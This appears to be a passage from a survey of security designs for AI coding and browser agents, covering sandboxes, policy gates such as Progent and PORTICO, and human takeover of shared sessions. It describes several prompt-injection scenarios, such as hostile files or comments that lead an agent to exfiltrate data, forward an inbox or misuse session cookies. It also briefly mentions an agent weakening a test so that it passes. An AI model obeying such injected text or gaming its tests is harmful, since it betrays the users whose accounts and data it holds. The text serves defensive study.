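Credential brokering extends the push proxy of Claude Code's cloud version to other services, so that their secrets also stay outside the sandbox. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy must decrypt it before adding the credential. Alternatively, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. Either way, the key can't be stolen from the sandbox, but the agent can still use it through any request the proxy forwards, so the proxy must also check requests. Anthropic fixed the leak in Cowork with this kind of check. Its new proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key in a planted file no longer works.

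### Two complete designs

SideKernel combines these pieces on one developer's Mac, where it runs Claude Code inside a microVM with a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers. Prasakis describes two protective boundaries. The south boundary, between the sandbox and the host, protects the host's programs and any files the developer hasn't shared with the sandbox. The north boundary, between the sandbox and all other machines, protects the shared files from theft and other people from a hostile agent.

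The south boundary is the stronger of the two. The agent works behind a separate kernel, a proxy on the host holds its credentials, and the agent needs the developer's approval to get a file from outside the current folder. Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the current folder, and any network service it starts in the sandbox automatically becomes available on the host.

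On the north side, SideKernel has only a switch that blocks all outgoing traffic except requests to Anthropic's service. Prasakis hasn't yet added a list of permitted addresses. To install the package in the repair job, the developer would have to turn the block off, giving the untrusted set-up script access to the whole internet while it runs. Even with the block on, files could leave through Anthropic's service, as they did from Cowork, unless something checks whose key each request carries.

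Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 yes-or-no tests of features related to the survey's complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. He built and tested SideKernel himself, and the tests measure convenience far more than resistance to attack. All four competitors can restrict outbound traffic to approved addresses, but SideKernel cannot.

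Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes community project, is for organisations that run many agents on shared servers. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines. The project adds a Sandbox object, which describes a single long-lived environment with a stable identity, and a controller that creates and maintains that environment. The name is slightly misleading, because the object mainly manages the environment's lifecycle. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* explains that isolation comes from an extra field in the description, which tells Kubernetes to use gVisor or Kata. Without that field, the environment gets the cluster's default, which may be an ordinary container. With either gVisor or Kata, the usual way to connect to a service inside the sandbox stops working, so the project supplies a router to replace it.

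Podala Narasimha builds on this design by running the agent separately from the code it writes. The agent sends that code to a disposable sandbox with gVisor or Kata, a read-only system disk and no Kubernetes credentials. The agent may contact only a name server, the model and a gateway to its tools. The code sandbox typically has no internet access, and a task that needs it should go through a proxy that inspects the traffic and trigger a request for approval. Starting a new sandbox for each session would be slow, so the project can keep a pool of them running in advance. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks or overhead, so it is unclear how often the network rules would interfere with real tasks.

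### Grading how firmly a limit holds

Product descriptions use "sandboxed" for very different protections. To make them comparable, georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, scores each product on seven layers, including isolation of computing, files, the network and credentials. The strength of each layer receives a score from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No protection |
| 1 | Cooperative: a process can simply ignore the limit |
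| 2 | Software enforces the limit |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and the process cannot undo it |
| 4 | Structural: the thing to attack is absent |

OpenAI's first Windows prototype would score 1 for the network because programs could ignore the network settings it changed. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely someone can adjust each control.

The results support the distinction between a strong boundary and a narrow policy. E2B, a hosted service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for computing but 1 for credentials, because the agent can freely read secrets in its environment. Claude Code on a local machine scores 3 each for computing, files and the network, and also 1 for credentials. georgebuilds considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials the most common set-up and calls it a false sense of security, but gives no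 figures for how common it is.

The scores are one person's judgements, in a first version that others have not yet reviewed. Some look generous, such as the 4 for a microVM, whose virtual machine monitor remains open to attack. georgebuilds also combines two products by taking the higher score on each layer, which is valid only if both cover the same processes. Claude Code's own sandbox, for instance, does not cover MCP servers, so its score for files does not apply to them.

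The accompanying guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, adds that a limit operating inside the boundary can be no stronger than the boundary, because a process that escapes the boundary also escapes the limit. Anthropic makes a related distinction among Cowork's six isolation mechanisms. Four depend on the guest's kernel, while the other two operate outside it and would keep working even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

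### What current agents enclose by default

The products that people actually use vary in how much of the agent they confine. The table follows Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts.

| | Claude Code, local | Codex, local | Claude Code, cloud | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On | On | On |
| Boundary | Process sandbox | Process sandbox | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
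| Inside | Shell commands | Shell commands | The whole session | Code that the agent runs |
| Outside | File tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers and connectors | The GitHub token | The agent loop, local MCP servers |
| Files | Reads nearly everything, writes to the project and a temporary folder | Reads nearly everything, writes to the project | Works on a copy of the repository | Sees only shared folders |
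| Network | Asks about each new domain | Blocked | Approved addresses | Approved addresses |

Neither local product, Claude Code or Codex, isolates the whole environment by default. Commands in both can read the developer's keys, so the network rules have to protect the keys. Claude Code has two further weak points, both described in an earlier edition of Anthropic's sandboxing guide. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may, by design, retry it outside the sandbox after asking the user. Administrators can turn off both behaviors.

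Tools outside the sandbox depend on other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks for approval before a connector or MCP tool does something destructive, but only if the tool's own metadata marks it as destructive. On georgebuilds' scale, this is a cooperative limit. Users can also undo a good default with a broad exception. The sample policy in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies the agent access to files of environment secrets and makes one configuration folder read-only, but it allows network access to every address under github.com. Anthropic's sandboxing guide lists github.com as a domain through which data can leak.

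A developer can close most of these gaps by running the entire agent, including the harness, inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic says this is necessary whenever Claude Code runs with its permission prompts switched off, because the built-in sandbox covers too little. With a per-command sandbox, the harness sits outside and can run a command unconfined, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead it to do so. The original Cowork ran everything inside a virtual machine, so no component could allow a command to run outside it.

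Anthropic gave up that arrangement when start-up failures made it impractical, and moved the agent loop back to the host. It judges the loss of security to be minimal because the code the agent executes still runs inside the virtual machine. That is true of shell commands and scripts, but Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need databases and other programs there. Actions taken through those servers run outside the virtual machine.

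## The case for authorising each action

Many of an agent's actions take effect on other people's computers. When an agent pushes code, sends an email or places an order, a sandbox around its own machine can allow or block the connection, but usually doesn't control what the agent does over it. People who favour authorising each action argue that a sandbox determines what an agent can reach, but not whether a particular use of a permitted resource serves the user's request. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) observes that a shell can run inside a container and still execute the wrong command.

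### From proposed call to decision

AgentWall is a policy gate for agents that run on a developer's own computer. When the agent proposes a tool call, the gate intercepts it before it has any effect and compares the type of action, the file path, the command or the network destination with written rules. It then allows the call, denies it or asks a person to decide. A separate component executes the calls that pass, and the gate logs every proposal, decision and outcome. In Aravind's own test of 14 calls, decisions took 0.2 milliseconds on average, and all took less than one millisecond.

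The gate has to be outside the model. Many agents come with similar rules in the model's instructions, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies those rules, and text it reads later can override them. They compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the software around it to the kernel, and a tool call to a system call. All four agents they tested fell short of this standard because each controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which it processed input. An attacker who took over the input processing might therefore also be able to disable the control.

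The gate must also cover every way an agent can cause an effect. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a gate that can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers. Tools built into the agent bypass this proxy, so covering them means adding the gate to the agent's own code. The shell is harder to cover because it is a single tool that can have almost any effect. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which tries to work out which files, network addresses and packages each command involves. If PORTICO can't classify a command, it refuses the command or requires explicit approval. But no gate of this kind can monitor a test run after it has started, which was NVIDIA's objection to relying on command checks alone.

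### A policy for the repair job

A small policy for the repair job might look like this. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, as in Progent, and the last column adds an expiry like PORTICO's.

| Rule | Tool | Condition | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read a file | Inside the project | The job ends |
| Forbid | Write a file | Settings and hook files | The job ends |
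| Allow | Write a file | Inside the project | The job ends |
| Allow | Run tests | The project's own test command | The job ends |
| Allow | Install a package | The missing package, from the approved registry | The tests pass |
| Allow | Push | This project's repository, repair branch only | The job ends |

In Progent, the gate selects the rules for the proposed tool and checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. The first rule whose conditions match determines the outcome. If none matches, the gate blocks the call.

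Suppose the agent has finished and proposes to push its changes to the repair branch. No rule forbids pushing, and the "allow" rule matches both the repository and the branch, so the gate lets the call through.

Now suppose the hostile file has led the agent to try to push data to the outsider's repository on the same code host. The gate finds the same "allow" rule, but the repository doesn't match the one in the rule. No other rule covers pushing, so the gate blocks the push. Progent would then send the agent an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it could continue the repair.

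The gate checks only what the rules cover. It would accept a push to the right branch even if the agent had weakened the test to make it pass. No one could have written the package rule at the start, so the policy also has to change during the job, when the agent may already have read the hostile file.

### Policies that change during a task

Progent uses a language model to write the first policy from the user's request and to propose updates as tool results arrive. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. One of the recent emails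 contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

Progent controls these updates by comparing the old and new policies. An update from policy P to P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows. This means the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks this by looking for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. The Slack limit passes automatically. Permission to send email would be an expansion, so the injection cannot add it without approval, even if it fools the model that writes the policy.

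The solver can identify an expansion but can't determine whether it is legitimate. The useful request to post on Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both came from emails, so a person or another rule has to distinguish them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted injections. With GPT-4o as the model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user. The results therefore show that a model can write fairly tight policies, but they don't test the guarantee against silent expansion. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates reduced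 the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to read, though this figure doesn't show whether people review such requests carefully. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its own restrictions. Comparing policies answers this objection only if whoever reviews expansions rejects the bad ones.

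CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is stricter. It works out the sequence of steps and the permitted flow of data from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Data the agent reads later can supply values for those steps but can't change their order or add new ones. In the repair job, the hostile file could not add a step that reads the keys. But the plan would have to allow in advance for a missing package and anything else the agent might discover.

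One drawback of such a plan is that the model writing it must anticipate the whole course of the task, as Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *ceLLMate*. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL affects how well agents complete their tasks and requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent can be added around an existing agent. A fixed plan can also contain branches that an attacker can exploit. According to Meng and colleagues, a later version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer screen is still vulnerable to an attacker who alters the screen so that the agent takes a valid but unintended branch.

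### Permissions between components

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) places the authorisation check between the parts of an agent system. Assistants that support third-party apps often load every app's description and data into one model's context, so a malicious email might direct the assistant to take documents from the user's cloud drive. IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate process with its own memory and its own instance of the language model. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and, with the user's permission, passes that app the data it needs.

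If the user asks to email a file from the cloud drive, the email app can't contact the drive app directly. It requests the function it needs from the hub, which returns a fixed format for the request and the response. The hub discards any message in the wrong format and relays the rest with the user's consent. Ordinary code relays the messages, so injected text has no model to influence at that point. The permission dialog also warns the user if the request doesn't fit the plan the hub made before any app ran.

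For 75.73% of the test queries, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than a version without isolation. Wu and colleagues found no loss of function on their benchmarks. But a fixed format gives much better protection for a date or a number than for free text. Free text can still contain an instruction, and the design relies on the user to notice it. IsolateGPT also doesn't protect an app from attacks on that app alone. A malicious email could still take over the email app and misuse its functions, although IsolateGPT asks the user before irreversible actions such as sending a message. The design would do less for the repair job, because a coding agent with a shell is effectively one large app.

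### Rules for a browser

An agent that uses a browser is harder to check because it acts through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click can open an email or delete one, depending on what is on the screen. Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to a site, but the agent reached it by another route. ceLLMate therefore checks the browser's HTTP requests. For example, adding a login key to a GitLab account eventually produces a particular kind of request to a particular address, whatever the agent clicks.

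The gate needs a description of what these requests do. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an "agent sitemap", which lists its security-relevant requests under names such as "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder". The site's developers, or another trusted party, also write a set of possible policies, one of which might allow purchases up to a chosen amount. A language model selects the policies that the user's task requires and fills in the amounts, and the user confirms them. The model receives only the user's request and the list of policies, so text on a web page can't influence its choice.

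If a spending limit lets an agent place orders under $50, the agent can still place two orders of $49 each, so ceLLMate can count requests as well. It has to store the order total and keep it up to date, because the total may appear only on the checkout page, which can disappear before the agent sends the order.

On 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and code hosts, three frontier models chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, and were correct between 81% and 97% of the time on the shopping tasks. A user who confirms the policies without reading them would miss these mistakes.

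Meng and colleagues tested enforcement by replacing the agent with scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab, as if an attacker already had full control. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is a fair test of enforcement, since the benchmark's existing injections rarely succeeded against current models. But all 12 required actions the policy forbade, and ceLLMate doesn't check what an agent writes in a comment if the policy allows comments. ceLLMate made a series of page loads take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the sitemap.

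The main obstacle is adoption. Meng and colleagues wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand, and every other site would need its own, updated whenever the site changes. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, they say protection falls back to what the browser offers today.

### Permissions that expire

A permission that was right when granted can become wrong within an hour, a problem Santos-Grueiro calls "lingering authority". In the repair job, the agent needs to install one package. If it can still install packages after the tests pass, an attacker can exploit that permission through an instruction the agent reads later.

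PORTICO starts from a written contract for the task, which lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end each temporary permission. When the agent makes a valid request, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works for one resource and one kind of action. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Only events from a trusted source count, so PORTICO itself must have started the tests, and the model can't extend or end a permission by claiming the work is finished.

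Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions. Both completed the same ten test runs. When the agent then tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other system allowed them all. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed. It doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that it does.

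The drawback is clearer, as agents finish fewer tasks. On a set of coding tasks that required temporary access, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 of 185 under either a fixed list of permitted tools or a coarse sandbox. A version of PORTICO that allowed no later requests completed only 21%, so temporary permissions recover most of the work that a narrow starting policy would block. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the system that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended permissions too early, and some agents didn't ask again. In the repair job, for example, ending the package permission when the first test passes would be too early if a second test needed another package.

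### Checks that go out of date

A gate can also make a correct decision about something that changes before the action takes place. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, the gate might inspect a script in the repository and allow the agent to run it, but another process might alter the script before it runs. An expiry date on the permission doesn't help, because the script can change while the permission is still valid.

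Browser agents are especially exposed to this problem because a page can change after the agent has decided where to click. Rashidi describes one study that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, and TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks for measuring it in agents more generally. By rewriting prompts, monitoring the state of the environment and combining separate tools into single operations, the benchmark's designers reduced the share of action sequences with such a flaw from 12% to only 8%.

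The best reply is to check again immediately before the action and prevent changes in between. Santos-Grueiro makes this a condition of PORTICO's guarantees, but tested it only with requests that arrived one at a time. ceLLMate slows rapid changes so that it can read the current total before an order goes through, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a complete solution needs the website's cooperation. Rashidi argues that MCP tools have the same weakness when an agent checks a tool's description once and trusts it from then on. Rechecking before each use might help there too, but he found no work that treats the two problems together.

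### Mistakes in the policy

A gate enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones. Rashidi reports that a study of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. He concludes that mistakes in writing policies may be at least as dangerous as failures to enforce them, and notes that every enforcement system in his review is designed on the assumption that the policy is correct.

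The study is strong evidence against relying on lists of forbidden commands, but it doesn't show that lists of permitted actions are equally fragile. Whoever writes a denylist has to think of every dangerous command, and anything missing from the list gets through. Progent's default is to block any call that no rule allows, so a missing rule makes the task fail or interrupts it, which somebody is likely to notice. But this default doesn't help when an "allow" rule is too broad.

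Rules can also be too strict. The only error in Aravind's 14-call test came from a rule meant to prevent deletion of the whole file system. The rule checked only the beginning of the path, so it also blocked the deletion of a temporary folder, which should have gone to a person for approval. This mistake was harmless, but a user who encounters many like it may turn the gate off.

A language model can write the policy, as in Progent, or choose from policies that experts have written, as in ceLLMate. A chosen policy is easier to check, but somebody must have prepared the options. PORTICO relies on a contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would write the same one. The writing time matters for routine work, because a developer who wants one test repaired won't spend longer on the contract than on the repair.

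### Why isolation and authorisation are hard to compare

Rashidi's review includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of them compares its system with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark. The two categories overlap somewhat. Rashidi counts IsolateGPT and ceLLMate as isolation, although both depend on rules about which requests are permitted.

The two kinds of system are separate because they are built to stop different attacks. Benchmarks for sandbox escape plant weaknesses in a container and record whether the agent can get out. A gate like PORTICO is designed on the assumption that the sandbox holds, and its claims exclude such attacks. AgentDojo counts harmful uses of email and banking tools that the agent is supposed to have, so a stronger kernel boundary would not change its results.

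Santos-Grueiro comes closest to a direct comparison. In 17 scenarios with tempting resources outside the task, the violation rate was 86% under a coarse sandbox and zero under PORTICO. But PORTICO's rules came from the same contract that defined a violation, and the sandbox never received them. The result shows that a general sandbox can't enforce task-specific limits, but not which approach would prevent more harm against an independent set of attacks. Both approaches completed all 14 tasks in real repositories without a violation.

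For now, the clearest way to compare the sandbox and the gate is by what each can do in principle. The table compares a sandbox that has a separate kernel and a list of approved addresses with a gate that uses the policy for the repair job, plus rules for any connected services.

| Event | Sandbox alone | Policy gate alone |
|---|---|---|
| A package's set-up script attacks the kernel | Contains it, unless the boundary also fails | Has already allowed the installation |
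| A test contacts an unknown address | Blocks the connection | Has already allowed the test run |
| The agent pushes to the wrong repository on an approved host | Allows it | Refuses it |
| The agent sends an email through a connected service | Has no control if the service runs outside | Can check the recipient |
| The agent overwrites a project file that the user wanted to keep | Allows it | Allows it, unless a rule protects that file |

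The last row is the problem of unrequested actions, which neither approach solves without better knowledge of what the user wants. In the first two rows, the gate needs a sandbox because programs can do things that don't appear in any tool call. The gate itself also needs protection. AgentWall, for instance, reads its policy from a file in the user's home directory, so something outside the agent's control has to prevent the agent's programs from changing that file.

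## The case for sharing the session with a person

Sandboxes and policy gates both depend on rules written in advance, and some obstacles don't fit such rules. An advertisement may cover the button the agent needs, or a site may require a password that nobody wants to give to a model. Advocates of shared sessions would let a person enter the agent's environment, deal with the obstacle and hand the work back.

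Piao, Min and colleagues (2025) make this case in *AgentBay*, a paper about a service of the same name run by their employer, Alibaba Cloud. They argue that agents are brittle and often fail at pop-up windows and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. They also argue that an agent should not hold its user's password, so it has to stop at a login page and wait for the user. In both situations they want a takeover, in which a person takes direct control of the session from the agent.

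Piao and colleagues point out that human supervision of agents often consists only of approving or rejecting a plan. That doesn't help when someone has to close an advertisement. Singh and colleagues include a means of intervention in their definition of an AI sandbox, along with isolation and monitoring. A shared session goes further because the person works inside the isolation boundary, so the agent may be able to access anything they type, paste or unlock there.

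### Where the agent works

The simplest arrangement puts the agent in the person's own desktop or browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how ChatGPT reads the screen, clicks and types in the apps and sites the user allows, and can fill out a form on a site where she has already signed in. OpenAI says a Chrome extension lets the agent use her existing browser profile, including its cookies and open tabs. She can step in at any time, and she rarely has to hand over a login because the browser already holds it. But the agent also starts with access to whatever she is signed in to. Anthropic warns that when Claude operates a user's computer directly, it isn't limited to the folders she has connected.

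Microsoft is testing an "agent workspace", in which each agent has its own Windows account and works in its own session on the user's machine while the user continues in hers (*Experimental Agentic Features*, 2025). According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries, which the company will defend under its usual servicing rules. Microsoft considers this arrangement more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the machine.

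An agent in this workspace can use any program installed for all users. It can also request read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview versions, Windows prompts the user for consent by default, and the user can set each agent to "always", "ask every time" or "never". The choice applies to all six folders together. In the repair job, the agent would be unable to reach private keys stored elsewhere in the developer's home directory, but if it needed a project in Documents, it would get access to her photographs too.

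The workspace supports working alongside an agent more than sharing a session with it. Microsoft wants users to be able to review the agent's steps, approve its plan and monitor its progress, but *Experimental Agentic Features* does not describe a way to take over the agent's desktop.

A remote machine with streamed takeover comes closest to a true shared session. The agent works on a provider's computer, and the person watches and can take control through a live view. AgentBay offers Windows, Linux, Android, browser and coding environments of this kind. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a narrower product, a remote browser that keeps working after the user closes her computer. ChatGPT asks her to take over when it gets stuck, and she can also request a link to take control.

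| | Person's own desktop or browser | Separate account on the same machine | Remote machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT with the Chrome extension | Windows agent workspace | AgentBay, ChatGPT's cloud browser |
| Logins at the start | Those the person's browser already holds | Those of the agent's own account | None, unless saved from an earlier session |
| Personal files | Those that the permitted apps can open | Six folders, with consent | Those that someone transfers |
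| How the person intervenes | Uses her own mouse and keyboard | Reviews and approves steps | Takes over the live stream |

### How AgentBay protects a session

AgentBay gives every session its own virtual machine, with a private file system and an isolated virtual network. The network blocks incoming connections and traffic between sessions unless a rule allows them. An agent that damages its own machine should therefore have no effect on Alibaba's servers or other customers.

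The agent's program and the person both connect through a single gateway, which filters common web attacks and checks access tokens. Each token expires quickly and grants only certain permissions, so a thief could use it only briefly and for limited purposes. The person's stream also passes through the gateway and is encrypted with TLS, the standard for web traffic. When the session ends, AgentBay destroys the virtual machine and its temporary data.

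The stream sends only the parts of the screen that have changed and chooses a compression method for each. Piao and colleagues measured an average of 117 milliseconds between a click and its visible result, compared with 122 for RDP, Microsoft's protocol for controlling a remote desktop, a difference few people would notice. The gap was clearer on weak networks. With a tenth of incoming packets lost, 8.55% of video frames arrived late, compared with 44.96% for RDP. Smoother streaming makes a takeover more comfortable, but it has little to do with security.

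Outbound traffic is a gap in this design because the default-deny policy covers only inbound connections and traffic between sessions. Alibaba Cloud's *AgentBay Security Whitepaper* makes customers responsible for restricting outbound traffic through firewall rules and lists of permitted domains. A customer who assumes that "default-deny" includes outbound traffic may leave open the route an attacker would use to steal data.

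This follows from how Alibaba Cloud divides responsibility. The company is responsible for the sandbox's integrity and isolation. The customer is responsible for security inside the sandbox and for the agent that controls it, including the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Customers also manage backups, encryption, session time limits and a spending cap on the key that opens sessions.

The division is partly reasonable, because a provider can't know which addresses a particular agent needs. But it leaves the customer to handle the threat that most concerns users of agents. If the hostile file in the repair job led the agent to send out everything in its session, the customer would bear the loss, even though the virtual machine and the gateway might both have worked as designed.

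### Handing over a login

Suppose the repair job runs on a remote machine, and the agent needs the log of a failed test from the company's build service, which compiles and tests every change. The service shows its logs only to signed-in staff. A handover could go like this:

1. The agent opens the log's address, finds a login page and asks for help. The harness pauses the loop.
2. The developer opens the live view and takes control of the browser.
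3. She types her password and a one-time code from her phone. The remote browser sends both to the build service.
4. The service checks them and returns a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests so that the service recognises her.
5. She returns control. The agent looks at the screen again, finds the log and continues the repair.

If the harness recorded nothing during the third step, the password never entered the model's message list, and no injected instruction can make the agent repeat it. A stolen password works until its owner changes it, and may also open other accounts where she reused it, whereas a session expires or ends when she signs out. Some sites also ask for the password again before changing it or closing an account, so a signed-in agent could not do either alone.

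But the cookie is still in the browser, which sends it with the agent's next request, so the build service treats the agent as the developer. The agent can read the log, as she intended, but it can also cancel builds, change settings or start a release if her account has permission. The hostile file can direct the agent to do any of these things, even though the handover kept her password from the agent.

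Notebookcheck, a technology news site, made this criticism of OpenAI's cloud browser under the heading "The password is not the problem". OpenAI acknowledges the risk in *ChatGPT agent*, a guide to a product it has since withdrawn. The guide describes an agent that reads a malicious comment while searching for a restaurant. The comment contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to an attacker's site. The agent's access to the email account would then let the attacker into a second account, even though neither the agent nor the attacker knew its password.

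The session cookie is also worth stealing, because someone who obtained it might be able to use it elsewhere until it expired. An agent that works only from screenshots usually can't see the cookie, but AgentBay also lets programs control the browser, and a code sample in Alibaba Cloud's *Browser persistence* reads the browser's cookies and prints them. An agent with that kind of access could copy a session cookie and send it to someone else if the egress rules allowed.

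The push proxy in the cloud version of Claude Code avoids this, but such a proxy has to interpret the service's requests, and many websites offer only a login page. For those sites, the developer can sign in with a separate account that can only read logs, which gives the agent little authority beyond what the repair needs.

### What the agent sees during a takeover

Hiding the password depends on what the harness records while the person types. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. Its successor, the cloud browser, accepted no credentials at launch, and a task stopped if a site required a login, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

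OpenAI later added a secure sign-in form, so the user doesn't have to take over the whole browser to log in. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI says that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, a separate model checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing. The user can also inspect the site's address and the live page. These checks matter because an agent hijacked by prompt injection could otherwise stop at a convincing copy of a login page and ask the user to sign in.

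Piao and colleagues write that AgentBay can stream the screen to the user and the agent at the same time, and they describe no mechanism that blanks the agent's view during a takeover. A password field normally shows only dots, but a username or one-time code may be legible, and software that can inspect the page may be able to read the password too. Unless the provider documents a way to blank the agent's view, a customer should make the harness stop observing the session before anyone types a secret.

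Recordings need the same care. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a remote browser for agents called AgentCore Browser, and says its optional session recording captures all browser interactions for later replay. This helps show what an agent did, but if the recording captures everything, it also includes what the person did.

Once the person hands control back, the agent sees whatever they left on the screen. If the developer signs in and lands on a page with her personal details, the agent's next screenshot contains them. In ChatGPT agent, screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems.

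### Input, clipboard and files

AgentCore Browser makes it explicit whether the agent or a person controls the mouse and keyboard. According to a guide from LlamaIndex, which makes software for building agents, one command pauses the automation so a person can operate the browser, and another returns control to the agent. The link to the live view expires after five minutes. AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* describes the same controls as part of the live view, so a person can also take over without waiting for the agent to ask.

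Alibaba is less consistent about who controls the session. Piao and colleagues write that an agent's program and a person can control it at the same time, while Alibaba Cloud's *Service support* describes them taking turns. Simultaneous control is risky during a login. If the agent clicks on a search box while the developer is typing her password, part of it may end up there in plain text.

Even with orderly turns, the agent may return to a screen that no longer matches its plan, which is another case of a check going out of date before the action. After a takeover, ChatGPT agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user again. A harness should at least take a new screenshot before it executes a click that the model chose earlier.

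People easily forget that the clipboard connects their machine to the agent's. They will want to paste a long password, and it may then stay on the remote clipboard, where the agent's programs can read it. Copying in the other direction is also dangerous, because a person could paste text from a hijacked agent into their own terminal.

For AppStream 2.0, a service that streams desktop programs, AWS recommends avoiding file transfer and, if customers need the clipboard, allowing them to paste only into the remote session. These limits are meant to stop data leaving the remote machine, and they don't protect a pasted password from an agent that is already there. Alibaba Cloud has similar clipboard and file rules for its cloud desktops, a separate service from AgentBay.

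AgentBay's streaming protocol can also redirect network connections and peripherals, which, according to Alibaba Cloud, lets the cloud environment sense and control the user's devices. That may be convenient when a task needs a local device. But remote execution protects the developer's laptop mainly because the agent can't reach it, and each redirected device reduces that protection.

### Whose action it was

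After a shared session, someone may need to know whether the agent or the person pressed a particular button. The Windows workspace offers the best basis for finding out, because the agent has a separate account and the operating system can record its actions under a different name. Microsoft aims to make all of an agent's actions distinguishable from the user's. Because Windows treats the agent as a separate user, a person who tries to shut down her computer while an agent is active may see a warning that someone else is still using it.

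In the login example, the agent and the developer both act through her account at the build service, whose logs are likely to show only her name. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, its cloud browser also signs each request cryptographically so that websites can verify that it came from ChatGPT. But the browser presumably signs requests during a takeover too, in which case the signature would identify the browser but not who was controlling it.

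The provider's own records have to show whether the agent or the person took an action. AgentBay gives every call from the agent's program a unique request number, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Core Concepts*. It also offers session playback, so a customer could in principle separate the program's commands from the person's input. ChatGPT agent's compliance logs included conversations but not the agent's individual actions. An employer investigating a mistaken purchase could see the request but might not be able to tell whether the agent or the employee had clicked the button.

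### What remains after the session

Piao and colleagues present destroying the virtual machine as a safeguard, and AgentBay discards a session's data by default, but customers can choose to keep it. With browser persistence, Alibaba Cloud saves cookies, stored site data and installed extensions for later sessions. One advertised benefit is that websites treat the agent as a returning visitor and are less likely to block it as a bot. A login can therefore remain saved after the virtual machine where the person typed the password is destroyed.

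OpenAI's cloud browser also stays signed in for future tasks until the login expires or the user clears the site's data. If a user signs in so that ChatGPT can compare electricity plans, an unrelated task weeks later could still have access to that account.

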